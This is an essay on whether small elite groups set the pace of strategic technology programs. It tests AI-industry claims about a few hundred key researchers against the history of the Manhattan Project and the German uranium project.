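# Small Elite Groups in Strategic Technology Programs, from the Manhattan Project to AI

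## The question and how history can test it

Strategic technology programs are large efforts to build something on which a country's security or economic standing may depend, such as an atomic bomb, a long-range rocket or, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They employ thousands of people and cost enormous sums, yet most accounts of them focus on a few individuals. The atomic bomb is associated with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed it, and the American moon landing with the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. How far such people set the speed of the work is partly a factual question about how much later the result would have come without them.

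AI has revived the question. Some people in and around the industry believe that a few hundred researchers, or fewer, set the pace of the field. Their favourite precedent is the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program that built the first atomic bombs with more than 100,000 workers and about $2 billion.

### Who holds the small-group view

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that "perhaps a few hundred people" understood where AI was heading, and that these same people were building it. He wrote that they might turn out to be a footnote, or might go down in history "like Szilard and Oppenheimer and Teller", three physicists of the atomic age. In *The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicts a government program for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do)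 by about 2027 or 2028. The chapter opens with the historian Spencer Weart tracing the world's bombs and nuclear power stations back to "a few people sitting at laboratory benches". Aschenbrenner expects the program's core team of "a few hundred researchers" to work at a guarded site once it begins. In the same sentence he mentions a trillion-dollar computing cluster, without saying whether the researchers or the cluster would have to wait for the other.

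He comes closer to an answer in another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, "Lock Down the Labs." There he argues that within a few years, the breakthroughs researchers were then working on would matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. Yet in the same chapter he rates better algorithms and more compute (the processing power used to train, test and run AI models) as about equally important to AI progress.

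Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has named smaller numbers. Explaining in a September 2025 interview why he had rebuilt the company's AI laboratory, he said "You need 50 to 100 people" who can "keep the whole thing in their head at once" (The Singju Post, 2025). He also listed what he could do for those people, including providing by far the most compute per researcher and "many hundreds of billions of dollars of capital". In Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, he again wanted the smallest group that could hold the project in mind, with more compute for each member than any competitor offered.

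In June 2026 Zuckerberg gave a lower number, "a dozen or a couple dozen". According to the transcript, CEO Interviews' *Biohub* (2026), the host had asked how Biohub, the biology research organisation that Zuckerberg funds with his wife Priscilla Chan, recruits AI scientists who could work for commercial firms. Earlier in the conversation Zuckerberg had said that biological models are smaller than language models because less data exists for them. *Zuckerberg says small elite teams can drive major AI breakthroughs* (Çıtak, 2026) reported his answer as a statement about AI in general, and the fuller quotation in Westfield's *Zuckerberg* does include the phrase "progress in AI". But because the question was about Biohub, and biological models are smaller, the number is a poor guide to what he thinks Meta's own laboratory needs.

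Others give figures in the same range. Blaze Media's opinion piece *Just hundreds of people control earth's future. What do they want?* approvingly quotes the entrepreneur Naveen Rao, who thinks that "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the expertise to train the most advanced models. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang also write that elite researchers drive AI's advances, but their way of counting gives thousands. For 2025, they tracked 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. These figures are compatible, because the size of the elite depends on whether one counts people who have published a good paper or people who know how to train a leading model.

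### Core group, pace, delay and bottleneck

The core group means the few people on whose knowledge or judgement a program is said to depend, as distinct from its whole workforce. In *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) put Meta's central team at about 50 members, while Fortune (2025) described thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers in the AI operation around it. Similarly, Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that thousands of people had access to the AI laboratories' most important secrets, but that probably only dozens at a given laboratory needed to know exactly how a given breakthrough worked.

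Pace is the time a program takes from the decision to start to the first working result, so it depends on which date counts as the start. Leo Szilard, the physicist who drafted Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the bomb, believed that slow officials had delayed the American project by at least a year, as Aschenbrenner himself recounts. Measuring from December 1941, when the full-scale effort began, leaves out that delay.

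Counterfactual delay is how much later the result would have come without a given person, group or piece of information. Nobody can observe it directly, because the program ran only once. Szilard's lost year is a similar estimate, but of how much sooner the result would have come with quicker officials, and Szilard had a grievance against those officials. The lost year is also a case of experts waiting for the state.

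A bottleneck is the input whose late arrival holds up the whole program, so that more of anything else does not speed it.

These terms let us separate three claims that people often confuse. The weakest is that experts were necessary, meaning that the program would have produced no result without anyone who understood the physics or the engineering. This is true, but it is equally true of other workers, such as welders. A stronger claim is that these particular experts were irreplaceable, meaning that the next-best people available would have failed or taken much longer. The third claim, that experts were the bottleneck, is about timing. It holds if money, materials and factories were ready while the program waited for expert work.

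A program may have an irreplaceable designer and still spend its last year waiting for a factory. Expert work may also be the bottleneck when no expert is irreplaceable, because the work is slow for anyone. Hiring more experts is the obvious remedy in that case, but it has limits. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a 2011 study of Wall Street research teams, which found that beyond some point, adding star performers made the results slightly worse.

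### An invented example: a design and a factory

Suppose a project needs a design, which takes 18 months, and a factory, which takes 30. Work on both starts on the same day, and the first working product appears as soon as both are ready. The project takes 30 months because the factory is the bottleneck, and the design could finish up to 12 months late without delaying the product.

Now suppose the best designer leaves at the start. If her replacement adds 6 months, the design is ready in month 24 and still waits half a year for the factory, so her departure does not delay the product. If the replacement adds 18 months, the design is ready in month 36. The first 12 of those extra months only use up the time the design would have spent waiting for the factory, but the remaining 6 delay the product. Design is now the bottleneck, which it was not while she was there.

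This assumes the builders can work without the finished design. If they have to wait for it, the total time is the design time plus the building time, and every month she saves shortens the total by a month.

| Arrangement | Designer | Design ready | Factory ready | First product | Delay from losing her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built side by side | Stays | Month 18 | Month 30 | Month 30 | – |
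| Built side by side | Leaves, adding 6 months | Month 24 | Month 30 | Month 30 | None |
| Built side by side | Leaves, adding 18 months | Month 36 | Month 30 | Month 36 | 6 months |
| Factory waits for design | Stays | Month 18 | Month 48 | Month 48 | – |
| Factory waits for design | Leaves, adding 6 months | Month 24 | Month 54 | Month 54 | 6 months |
| Factory waits for design | Leaves, adding 18 months | Month 36 | Month 66 | Month 66 | 18 months |

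The designer is equally talented in every row, but the number of months she saves depends on how long the factory takes to build and whether construction can start without her. Real programs fall somewhere between the two arrangements, since builders can usually pour foundations before the drawings are complete. A manager who pays for an early start on construction makes the schedule depend less on the designer, even though her work is the same.

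### Four tests and their weaknesses

The share test compares the core group's staff and budget with the program's totals. It is easy to run, but a small share of the budget does not mean the group is unimportant. The designer in the example might receive a thousandth of the project's money, yet losing her could delay the project by half a year or more. The result also depends on how the group is defined, as the figures for Meta suggest. The test does show where the managers thought the expensive difficulties lay.

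A removal test looks at what happened to a program when key people died, resigned, were purged or otherwise lost access to the work. It is the closest history comes to an experiment, but it is badly controlled. If a chief designer dies in the year the government cuts the funds, either event could have caused the delay that follows. The test can also miss a designer's importance if she leaves after finishing her work, as she would in month 20 of the example, because her departure will look harmless. Journalists already apply this reasoning to AI. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, connected the departure of researchers from Google's AI laboratory with doubts about its parent company's place at the forefront. The departures may slow the laboratory down, but researchers also leave a laboratory because they think it is already slowing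 down, in which case the departures are a result of its problems rather than their cause.

The transfer test examines what happened when key people or their knowledge moved to another country or firm. It is especially relevant to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people carry and that documents do not fully convey. If a rival had the documents for years and made progress only when the people arrived, tacit knowledge probably mattered. But other things often change at the same time. The people may bring hardware and drawings, and they may arrive just as their new hosts decide to spend heavily. Blaze Media credits the transfer of von Braun's team with enabling American achievements in the space race, which attributes the whole result to the team. The test can also understate the newcomers' importance, because a transfer may produce little if the hosts have no suitable industry or keep the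 newcomers away from the main work.

The final test, duplication, is whether a rival group reached the same result independently, and how soon. If it did so within a year or two, the first group can hardly have been irreplaceable, although experts of some kind may still have been necessary in both places. Independence is hard to establish, because a rival may have spies, read the same journals, or simply know that the result is possible and that its effort will not be wasted. RAND describes this problem in AI, where insights about algorithms are often compact and easy to transfer, and can leak through many channels. Two laboratories that announce the same advance a few months apart may therefore have relied on a single shared idea.

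None of these tests identifies the bottleneck unless we also know whether the design was ready before or after the factory delivered.

### Why fissile material takes large plants

In the nuclear programs, the equivalent of the factory is the plants that make fissile material. This material, either uranium-235 or plutonium, can sustain the chain reaction in an atomic bomb.

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron (one of the particles that make up nuclei), it may break in two, releasing energy and a few new neutrons. If, on average, at least one of these splits another nucleus, the process sustains itself in what physicists call a chain reaction. Aschenbrenner reprints a passage from Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb in which Szilard presents early evidence that each fission releases at least two neutrons. Some of Szilard's colleagues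 concluded from his data that an explosive was certainly possible, but the Danish physicist Niels Bohr answered that this did not necessarily follow.

One large obstacle is that only about seven of every thousand atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction. The other 993 or so are the heavier uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons but cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment means raising the proportion of uranium-235. Ordinary chemistry can barely separate the two kinds of atom because they behave almost identically, so enrichment has to exploit a difference in weight of little more than 1 percent. Each pass through a separating device typically raises the proportion only slightly, so a plant repeats the step many times, using a great deal of machinery and electricity. Even with perfect recovery, one kilogram of uranium-235 requires about 140 kilograms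 of natural uranium.

Making plutonium avoids the need to enrich uranium, but it requires large reactors and a shielded chemical plant. A reactor keeps a chain reaction running at a steady, controlled rate. It can run on natural uranium if the fuel sits in a material that slows neutrons down, such as very pure graphite or heavy water (water containing a rarer, heavier form of hydrogen). Uranium-238 atoms absorb some of the neutrons and turn into plutonium over the following days. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium. However, a tonne of fuel from an early reactor of this kind yields well under a kilogram of plutonium, and the used fuel is so radioactive that chemists must do the separation by remote control behind thick walls.

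On either route, construction only partly overlaps with the physicists' work. Builders can clear a site early, but they cannot order hundreds of tonnes of graphite until someone has shown that it will work. A wrong measurement at that stage can commit a program to a slower approach for years.

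## The Manhattan Project, 1939–1945

### The people who got it started

Einstein signed Szilard's letter to Roosevelt in August 1939. On 19 October the president replied that he had set up a committee to study uranium, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). The committee, chaired by the government physicist Lyman Briggs, achieved very little over the next two years. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, estimates that the United States spent $15 million on the bomb before late 1942 and more than 100 times as much in the next three years.

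British physicists pushed the bomb project forward. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees from Nazism at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need much less uranium-235 than others had assumed, little enough for a factory to produce. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they told the British government that such a bomb would release as much energy as about 1,000 tons of dynamite. They gave the memorandum to Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist at the university, who forwarded it to the government's scientific advisers on air warfare. The advisers had a committee, code-named MAUD, investigate it. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch and Peierls could not be members because they were refugees, but they served as consultants. In July 1941 the committee reported that a uranium bomb was feasible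 and that the first could be ready by the end of 1943.

That month a draft of the report reached Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, and his deputy James Conant, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Briggs also had a copy. When Oliphant flew to the United States in August, he found that Briggs had not shown it to his committee, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Vannevar Bush and Ernest Lawrence*. Oliphant took the British results directly to Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist, who began lobbying for a much larger effort. Conant needed persuading. In September, he admitted he had argued that the uranium project should "be put in wraps for the duration of the war", according to the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014).

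On 9 October 1941 Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, the president told him to move as quickly as possible but not to go beyond research and development without a further decision. A review under the physicist Arthur Compton then estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50–100 million, though the enrichment plants eventually cost about $1 billion. Roosevelt returned the review with a handwritten "OK" in January 1942.

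### How much later without them?

Perhaps a dozen people, most of them physicists, had brought the idea of an atomic bomb to the point where a government would pay for it, though some mattered more than others.

In *A bomb without Einstein?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) doubts that the famous letter made much difference. Roosevelt had already heard about fission, and by early 1941 the committee he set up in response to the letter had failed to convince the senior science administrators that a bomb was worth trying to build. By contrast, *Dawn of a Thousand Sun*, an essay in counterfactual history, traces the later decisions back to the letter, and Ord gives Szilard the largest role in getting the government involved. The committee did give a small grant for graphite to Szilard and Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who led the reactor work, which counts in the letter's favour.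 But the committee also set the MAUD report aside, so it is unlikely to have saved the program much time.

The British contribution is harder to discount. Wellerstein thinks that without it, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945, and Ord agrees that an American bomb during the war would have been very unlikely. Ord quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the project from September 1942, calling British help "helpful but not vital", but also saying that without British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima.

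Claims that there would have been no wartime bomb without the British are weaker than they sound, because they are compatible with a delay of one month or of several years. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August 1945, only a month after the first test, so a delay of about a month would have pushed the bomb past the date the war actually ended.

Bush had the MAUD draft before Oliphant landed, so without Oliphant alone the program might have lost some weeks or months of lobbying. If Frisch and Peierls had never written their memorandum, Bush would have had only a disappointing American review from July 1941 and a deputy who wanted to shelve the work. Even then, someone else would probably have done the calculation. Ord notes that Soviet physicists independently reached one of its central points. The attack on Pearl Harbor in December would also have made officials in Washington more willing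 to listen. Ord estimates that individuals in general may have shifted the date of a working bomb "by up to a year or more", which seems a reasonable guess for the British group as a whole.

Each month the advocates lost at this stage delayed the whole project by a month, because nobody could order a billion-dollar plant until the president had agreed to it. The first test came three years and nine months after Roosevelt's meeting with Bush, which was itself two years after his reply to Einstein. During those two years, a few physicists were ready to go faster but the government was not.

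### The share test

Once the government had committed itself to the program, the physicists became a very small part of it. Contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report used in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for at most a couple of thousand of them, not counting the soldiers who worked there.

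Peak employment understates how many people worked on the project, because turnover was high. Among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, it averaged 20 percent a month. The project had made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of them came by August 1945. He assumed an average monthly turnover of 17 percent, which roughly reproduces the known total. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* gives a figure of "well over 600,000 people", but this probably overstates the wartime workforce because it includes postwar hires and may count some workers twice.

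Nobody carefully counted the scientists. Ord reports an Atomic Heritage Foundation estimate of 6,000 to 10,000, with a third to a half of them at Los Alamos. That would be roughly 1 to 2 percent of the wartime hires.

The money tells a similar story. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, gives the costs through the end of 1945:

| Site or item | What it was for | Cost (1945 dollars) | Share |
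|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Mainly uranium enrichment | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | Plutonium production | $390 million | 21% |
| Special materials | Mostly uranium; also graphite and fluorine | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Bomb design | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | Work outside the main sites | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | Administration | $37 million | 2% |
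| Heavy water plants | Backup in case graphite failed | $27 million | 1% |
| Total | | $1,890 million | |

One enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, K-25, cost almost seven times as much as Los Alamos. Nearly three-quarters of the project's spending went to construction rather than operations.

Ord points out that scientists were cheap to hire but very hard to find. An extra billion dollars would have bought another factory, but he doubts that any of the countries could have gained many more elite scientists between the discovery of fission and the end of the war.

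Costs were also high because no one knew in 1942 which way of making fissile material would work, so the project paid for several at once. It built three kinds of enrichment plant, the Hanford reactors, and heavy water plants whose product it hardly used during the war. A physicist who could have picked the best method in advance would have saved hundreds of millions of dollars, but might not have saved any time, because the plant for it would still have taken just as long to build.

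### Plutonium that would not work in a gun

In 1944 the program ran into two problems that money alone could not solve. The first was at Los Alamos, which had planned to use a gun that fired one piece of material into another for both uranium and plutonium. This looked feasible based on tiny plutonium samples made with a cyclotron, a kind of particle accelerator. That spring the first plutonium from a reactor arrived, and Emilio Segrè, an Italian physicist and former student of Fermi, found that its atoms split spontaneously far more often than those in the earlier samples.

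The cause was a second form of the element, plutonium-240, which builds up when plutonium stays in a reactor and absorbs more neutrons. As Ord explains, plutonium-240 was practically impossible to separate out, and it made the chain reaction likely to start before a gun could bring the pieces together. The bomb would then have fizzled. In July, with Hanford still under construction, Oppenheimer gave up on the plutonium gun.

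Los Alamos had an alternative in implosion, which uses explosives to crush the material inwards from all sides. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer had proposed it in April 1943. Most of his colleagues were sceptical, and he pursued it with a small group. Interest grew that autumn after a visit from the mathematician John von Neumann, who knew the theory of explosions and argued that a faster implosion could work and would need less plutonium. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist and one of the country's leading experts on explosives, came to the laboratory soon afterwards and took over the implosion work from Neddermeyer in June 1944. In August Oppenheimer reorganised Los Alamos around implosion, giving Kistiakowsky a new explosives division and the physicist Robert Bacher another for the physics of the weapon.

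Ord thinks the implosion bomb probably would not have been possible in time without von Neumann, Kistiakowsky and the physicist Edward Teller. The case for Kistiakowsky is good, since few people in the country could have run his division. The physicist Richard Tolman had raised something similar to Neddermeyer's idea in 1942, but Neddermeyer's persistence gave the laboratory over a year's head start. Another competent physicist would have found what Segrè found in the same samples, but the laboratory would have lost more than half a year if nobody had looked until Hanford began deliveries in February 1945.

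Foreseeing the problem at the outset might not have helped, though. Ord suggests that physicists might then have abandoned plutonium altogether, because implosion looked so difficult.

The implosion group had a far greater effect on the number of bombs than on the date of the first explosion. Segrè's discovery did not affect the uranium bomb, which could still use the gun design, and Ord rates the gun as easy to design compared with other parts of the project. If the implosion group had failed completely, the first atomic explosion would probably have been the one over Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, three weeks later than the July test. But Wellerstein (2025), in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, estimates that Oak Ridge would not have supplied enough uranium for a second gun-type bomb until mid-September, and that a program with only such bombs would have produced one about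 every two months.

The designers who seem hardest to replace brought the first working bomb forward by weeks. Their larger achievement was making Hanford's plutonium usable in a weapon, which let the United States drop a second bomb three days after the first.

### The reactor that shut itself down

The other problem was at Hanford. DuPont, the chemical company that built and ran the site, started the first reactor there on 26 September 1944. Within hours of the reactor reaching substantial power, its output began to fall, and by the following evening it had stopped. It recovered during the night, then lost power again.

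John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist working with DuPont, used the timing of the cycle to identify the cause. Fission was producing a radioactive form of iodine that decayed within hours into xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons extremely well. As the xenon accumulated, it absorbed neutrons needed to sustain the chain reaction. Once the reactor had stopped, the xenon decayed and the chain reaction could start again. Fermi was at Hanford for the start-up, and he and his colleagues agreed on the diagnosis within days.

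The remedy was to load more uranium, so that the reactor had enough neutrons to spare. This was possible only because DuPont's engineers, particularly George Graves, had insisted on leaving room for 2,004 fuel tubes in case the calculations had missed something. The Chicago physicists' original design had called for about 1,500. Several physicists had complained that the extra tubes were a waste of time and money, but Wheeler had not, because he already worried that some product of fission might absorb neutrons. DuPont now connected and filled the extra tubes, and Hanford shipped its first plutonium in February 1945.

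Without the spare tubes, DuPont might have had to build a new reactor core, because workers could not easily have drilled hundreds of new channels through a block of radioactive graphite. The two other reactors then under construction would also have needed changes. This work would probably have delayed the plutonium by many months.

Both the small group and the industrial firm deserve credit here. It took a very good physicist to explain the shutdown so quickly, and Hanford had several on hand. But the explanation was useful because engineers had already built in a margin without knowing what would go wrong. Groves shared their attitude. In a 1965 conversation, the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, he talked about the importance of redundancy in designing both the bomb and the plants. A project that builds in margins depends less on its experts being right the first time,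 though it still needs somebody who can work out why they were wrong.

### What fixed the date of the test

According to the Department of Energy, the project was spending $100 million a month in mid-1944, and it was still unclear whether either site would produce enough material before the war ended. A year later the two bombs were ready within weeks of each other, though different things had held them up.

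Uranium production was the bottleneck for the uranium bomb. Los Alamos had the rest of the bomb ready by early May 1945. By Wellerstein's figures, Oak Ridge had shipped about 70 percent of the required uranium by 20 May, and had shipped enough for one bomb only around the middle of July.

The case of the plutonium bomb is less clear. At the start of May, Los Alamos had less than a fifth of the plutonium it needed. By 30 May it had received roughly enough for one bomb, and by the end of June enough for a second. These figures are approximate because Wellerstein read them off a published graph. They also count plutonium as it arrived, before chemists and metallurgists had purified and shaped it. According to *The Manhattan Project*, they had worked out how to process it only just before it began to arrive in quantity.

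The test took place on 16 July, about six and a half weeks after the first bomb's worth of plutonium had arrived. The laboratory had originally planned to fire on 4 July, but moulds for casting the explosive charges came late and the plutonium schedule was tight, so in mid-June Oppenheimer put the test back to 13 July at the earliest. Bainbridge's *Final Preparations for Rehearsals and Test* describes how, on 30 June, every division leader gave the earliest date his work could be ready, and the test moved to 16 July. Forecasters expected better weather on 18 and 19 July, but Truman wanted the result for the Allied conference at Potsdam, which was about to open.

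| | Uranium bomb | Plutonium bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon ready apart from its fissile material | Early May 1945 | Mid-July 1945 |
| Enough material for one bomb | Mid-July 1945 | About 30 May 1945, before processing |
| First explosion | 6 August 1945, Hiroshima | 16 July 1945, New Mexico test |
| What came last | Uranium from Oak Ridge | Explosives, plutonium processing and test preparations |

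Plutonium supply and the laboratory's work both limited how early the July test could take place, but at different times. Until the end of May, there was too little plutonium for a test, however good the design. After that, the laboratory's work determined the date. If Los Alamos had finished everything else early, the test might have taken place a few weeks sooner. The gain would certainly have been less than the six and a half weeks between the plutonium's arrival and the explosion, because Los Alamos still had to turn the plutonium into a usable part. A two-month delay at Hanford would have postponed the test by several weeks even if the designers had made no mistakes.

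The scarcity of plutonium also helps explain why the scientists held a test at all. According to *The Road to Trinity* (Whitacre, 2020), they were fairly confident in the implosion design, but not enough to drop a large part of the world's plutonium on enemy territory without trying the weapon first.

Wellerstein argues that, after the test, the supply of fissile material determined when the bombings took place. The military order of 25 July fits this. *Were there alternatives to the atomic bombings?* (2015) records that the order allowed the first bomb to be dropped as soon as the weather was suitable after about 3 August, and further bombs whenever the project staff had them ready. Weather then delayed the Hiroshima mission until 6 August and brought the second mission forward from 11 to 9 August. Ord treats the three-day gap between the two bombs as a sign of how well the project kept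 to its timetable, but the gap was partly due to the weather forecast.

### Groves or Oppenheimer?

Groves and Oppenheimer both stayed until the end of the war, so their importance can't be tested by how the project fared after losing either man. The remaining evidence is the judgement of people who knew or studied them, and the sharp change in the project after Groves arrived.

Groves was an Army engineer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon. Within days of taking over the project in September 1942, he approved the purchase of the Oak Ridge site and secured a higher priority for scarce materials, both of which had been stalled for months. His biographer Robert Norris, in the Nuclear Museum's *Meet General Groves*, says it is highly unlikely that the project would have finished the bomb when it did without him. The philosopher Ray Monk's *Prelude to Hiroshima* (2003) also places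 Groves rather than Oppenheimer at the centre of the project. Groves liked to recall that in December 1944 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, refused to let him fly to London because he could not be replaced.

*General Groves invented the atomic bomb, not Oppenheimer* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) points out that Groves could have claimed the credit in August 1945 but chose to present Oppenheimer as the bomb's creator. Whatever Groves's motives were, Oppenheimer's fame is poor evidence of how much he affected the schedule.

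Secrecy also led the public to see the bomb as the work of physicists. Wellerstein explains that the government could safely publish much of the physics, which scientists around the world already knew, while it held back the chemistry, the metallurgy and the details of the plants. He considers the bomb arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research, and finds that both Groves and Oppenheimer saw it in much this way. Testifying to Congress in 1945, Oppenheimer deplored scientists' tendency to pretend that they had done the job with their own hands. Without scientists there would have been no bomb, he said, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

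Groves may deserve less praise than he gets, because his arrival coincided with a great deal more money and a country newly at war, which would also have helped a less forceful general. He may also have made at least one serious mistake. In Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford recalls Teller telling him that Groves's 1942 decision about how to enrich uranium had delayed the end of the war by about a year. Teller thought Groves should have backed centrifuges, which separate the two kinds of uranium by spinning them. Benford was recalling a lunchtime conversation decades later, and a full year is hard to believe when nobody had a centrifuge that worked well enough. Still, Ord agrees that the project probably gave up on centrifuges too early, since small teams made them work after the war with fairly minor innovations.

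Oppenheimer's success as a director was unexpected. He had almost no administrative experience, and none of the people Groves consulted showed much enthusiasm for him, according to Groves's memoir, excerpted in *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind* (2025). Yet *He very often managed to ignore complexity* quotes Teller as later writing that he knew of no one whose work as a laboratory director began to compare with Oppenheimer's. Teller had testified against Oppenheimer at his 1954 security hearing, so he had no obvious reason to flatter him. The bomb would almost certainly still have been invented without Oppenheimer, as The Independent argues, but it is unclear when.

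Groves looks harder to replace than Oppenheimer, judging by how soon a bomb was ready. The rest of the uranium bomb was ready about ten weeks before its uranium, so a somewhat weaker laboratory director could have taken two months longer on that design without delaying the bomb. A month's delay in building Oak Ridge would have delayed it by roughly a month. Oppenheimer mattered more for the implosion bomb, where a worse director might have taken half a year longer or failed outright, but even then the uranium bomb would have been ready in August.

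Groves chose Oppenheimer, which complicates the comparison. In Mitchell's *General Leslie R. Groves* (2023), the laboratory historian Roger Meade says that Los Alamos exists because of Groves, and gives the hiring of Oppenheimer as one reason. If he is right, Groves also deserves part of the credit for what Oppenheimer achieved. But being harder to replace does not make Groves irreplaceable. The Army had other capable engineers, and much of the building depended on firms such as DuPont that already knew how to run huge projects. Persuading DuPont to take part was one of Groves's accomplishments. According to Teller, Groves had serious doubts about the bomb and hid them completely from the company's sceptical engineers.

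### Those who left or objected

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British mission, left in December 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb program. He later described this as a decision of conscience. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports a less tidy account by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown. Rotblat had refused to take British or American nationality, and Groves worried about foreign scientists carrying secrets home after the war. Brown argues that the head of the British mission, James Chadwick, wanted to calm a quarrel with Groves over some French scientists and found it convenient to remove people who were not British. (The security effort was less successful with another member of the mission, Klaus Fuchs, who was passing secrets to the Soviet Union.)

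Whichever account is right, Rotblat's departure did not change the schedule. He was one of several thousand scientists, and the implosion work already had its leaders and staff when he left. Losing Kistiakowsky that month would have been a much more serious test of whether one scientist's departure could delay the project.

Szilard stayed in the project and tried to stop the bomb's use. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes how fear of a German bomb had been fading since 1943 and many scientists had begun to worry instead about the world after the war. On 17 July 1945, the day after the test, Szilard completed a petition to President Truman with 70 signatures. It asked him not to use atomic bombs against Japan unless Japan had been told the detailed terms of surrender and had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility involved. The petition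 reached Stimson's office on 1 August, a week after the order to use the bombs had gone out, and Truman never saw it.

Not all the scientists agreed with Szilard. In June Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton had advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The signatories also had little power to delay the bombs. Most of them worked at the Chicago laboratory, which had designed the reactors. By July 1945 DuPont was running those reactors at Hanford, and the August bombs would have been ready even if everyone who signed had stopped work the day they signed.

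## The German uranium project: leading physicists without an industry

### An early start on a small budget

German physicists interested their government in uranium without two years of lobbying. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938, and by the following April the Reich Research Council, a state body for planning research, had convened a group of scientists to study its uses. When war began in September 1939, the Army Ordnance Office, which developed the army's weapons, took over this "Uranium Club". The Nazis had driven many physicists abroad, including Peierls, but Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics and winner of the 1932 Nobel Prize, had stayed. In December 1939 he sent the army a theoretical report on how to build a reactor.

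The club never approached the size of the Manhattan Project. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, cite an estimate of about 10 million marks for its wartime budget. That was $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, or roughly a five-hundredth of American spending on the bomb. They argue that spending a mark burdened the German economy about as much as spending a dollar burdened the American one, which would make the budget closer to a two-hundredth. The staff figure of about 70 scientists at the peak in 1942 is less reliable, since it comes from MiGFlug's *Hitler’s Bomb Died on a Frozen Plateau*, a popular account on a company website. The share test gives an odd result here because the core group made up almost the whole program.

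At first the small budget did little to slow laboratory work. Around May 1942, Heisenberg and Robert Döpel, working in Leipzig, built a pile (an experimental stack of uranium and a material that slows neutrons) that gave out more neutrons than its source put in. Fermi's group in Chicago reached the same stage a month or two later. The Leipzig pile held 570 kg of uranium. By December Fermi had more than 40,000 kg of uranium metal and oxide and over 350,000 kg of graphite, and his new pile sustained a chain reaction.

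| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime cost | About 10 million marks | About $1.9 billion |
| Scientists | About 70 in 1942 | 6,000 to 10,000 |
| First pile to multiply neutrons | About May 1942 | June or July 1942 |
| First self-sustaining reactor | None | December 1942 |

By the duplication test, the physicists in Leipzig kept up with Fermi until the next step required about seventy times as much uranium.

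The project also had no equivalent of Groves. Its organiser, Kurt Diebner, was a physicist with the lowest civil service rank open to a university graduate. Karl Becker, the general who had put him in charge, was a trained chemist, but he killed himself in April 1940 after the high command blamed his office for ammunition shortages. His successor, Emil Leeb, had no ties to science. From an American paper published two months after Becker's death, German physicists could work out that a reactor would produce a new element suitable for a bomb. According to Popp and colleagues, Leeb's office did nothing about it. Wellerstein's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) lists poor coordination and a lack of shared knowledge among the program's many problems.

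### The decisions of 1942

In December 1941 the German advance stalled outside Moscow and the United States entered the war. Army Ordnance now wanted to fund only research that was certain to be useful in the foreseeable future. In its review of the uranium work, dated 28 February 1942, it could not estimate when an explosive might be possible. The army judged that the project would not affect the war soon enough and handed it back to the Research Council.

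The physicists had another chance on 4 June, when Heisenberg spoke to Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and a group of senior officers. According to the introduction to German History in Documents and Images' *Heimlich aufgezeichnete Unterhaltungen deutscher Kernphysiker auf Farm Hall*, they told Speer that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources they had. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* treats this as the decisive meeting, after which Germany gave up on building a bomb.

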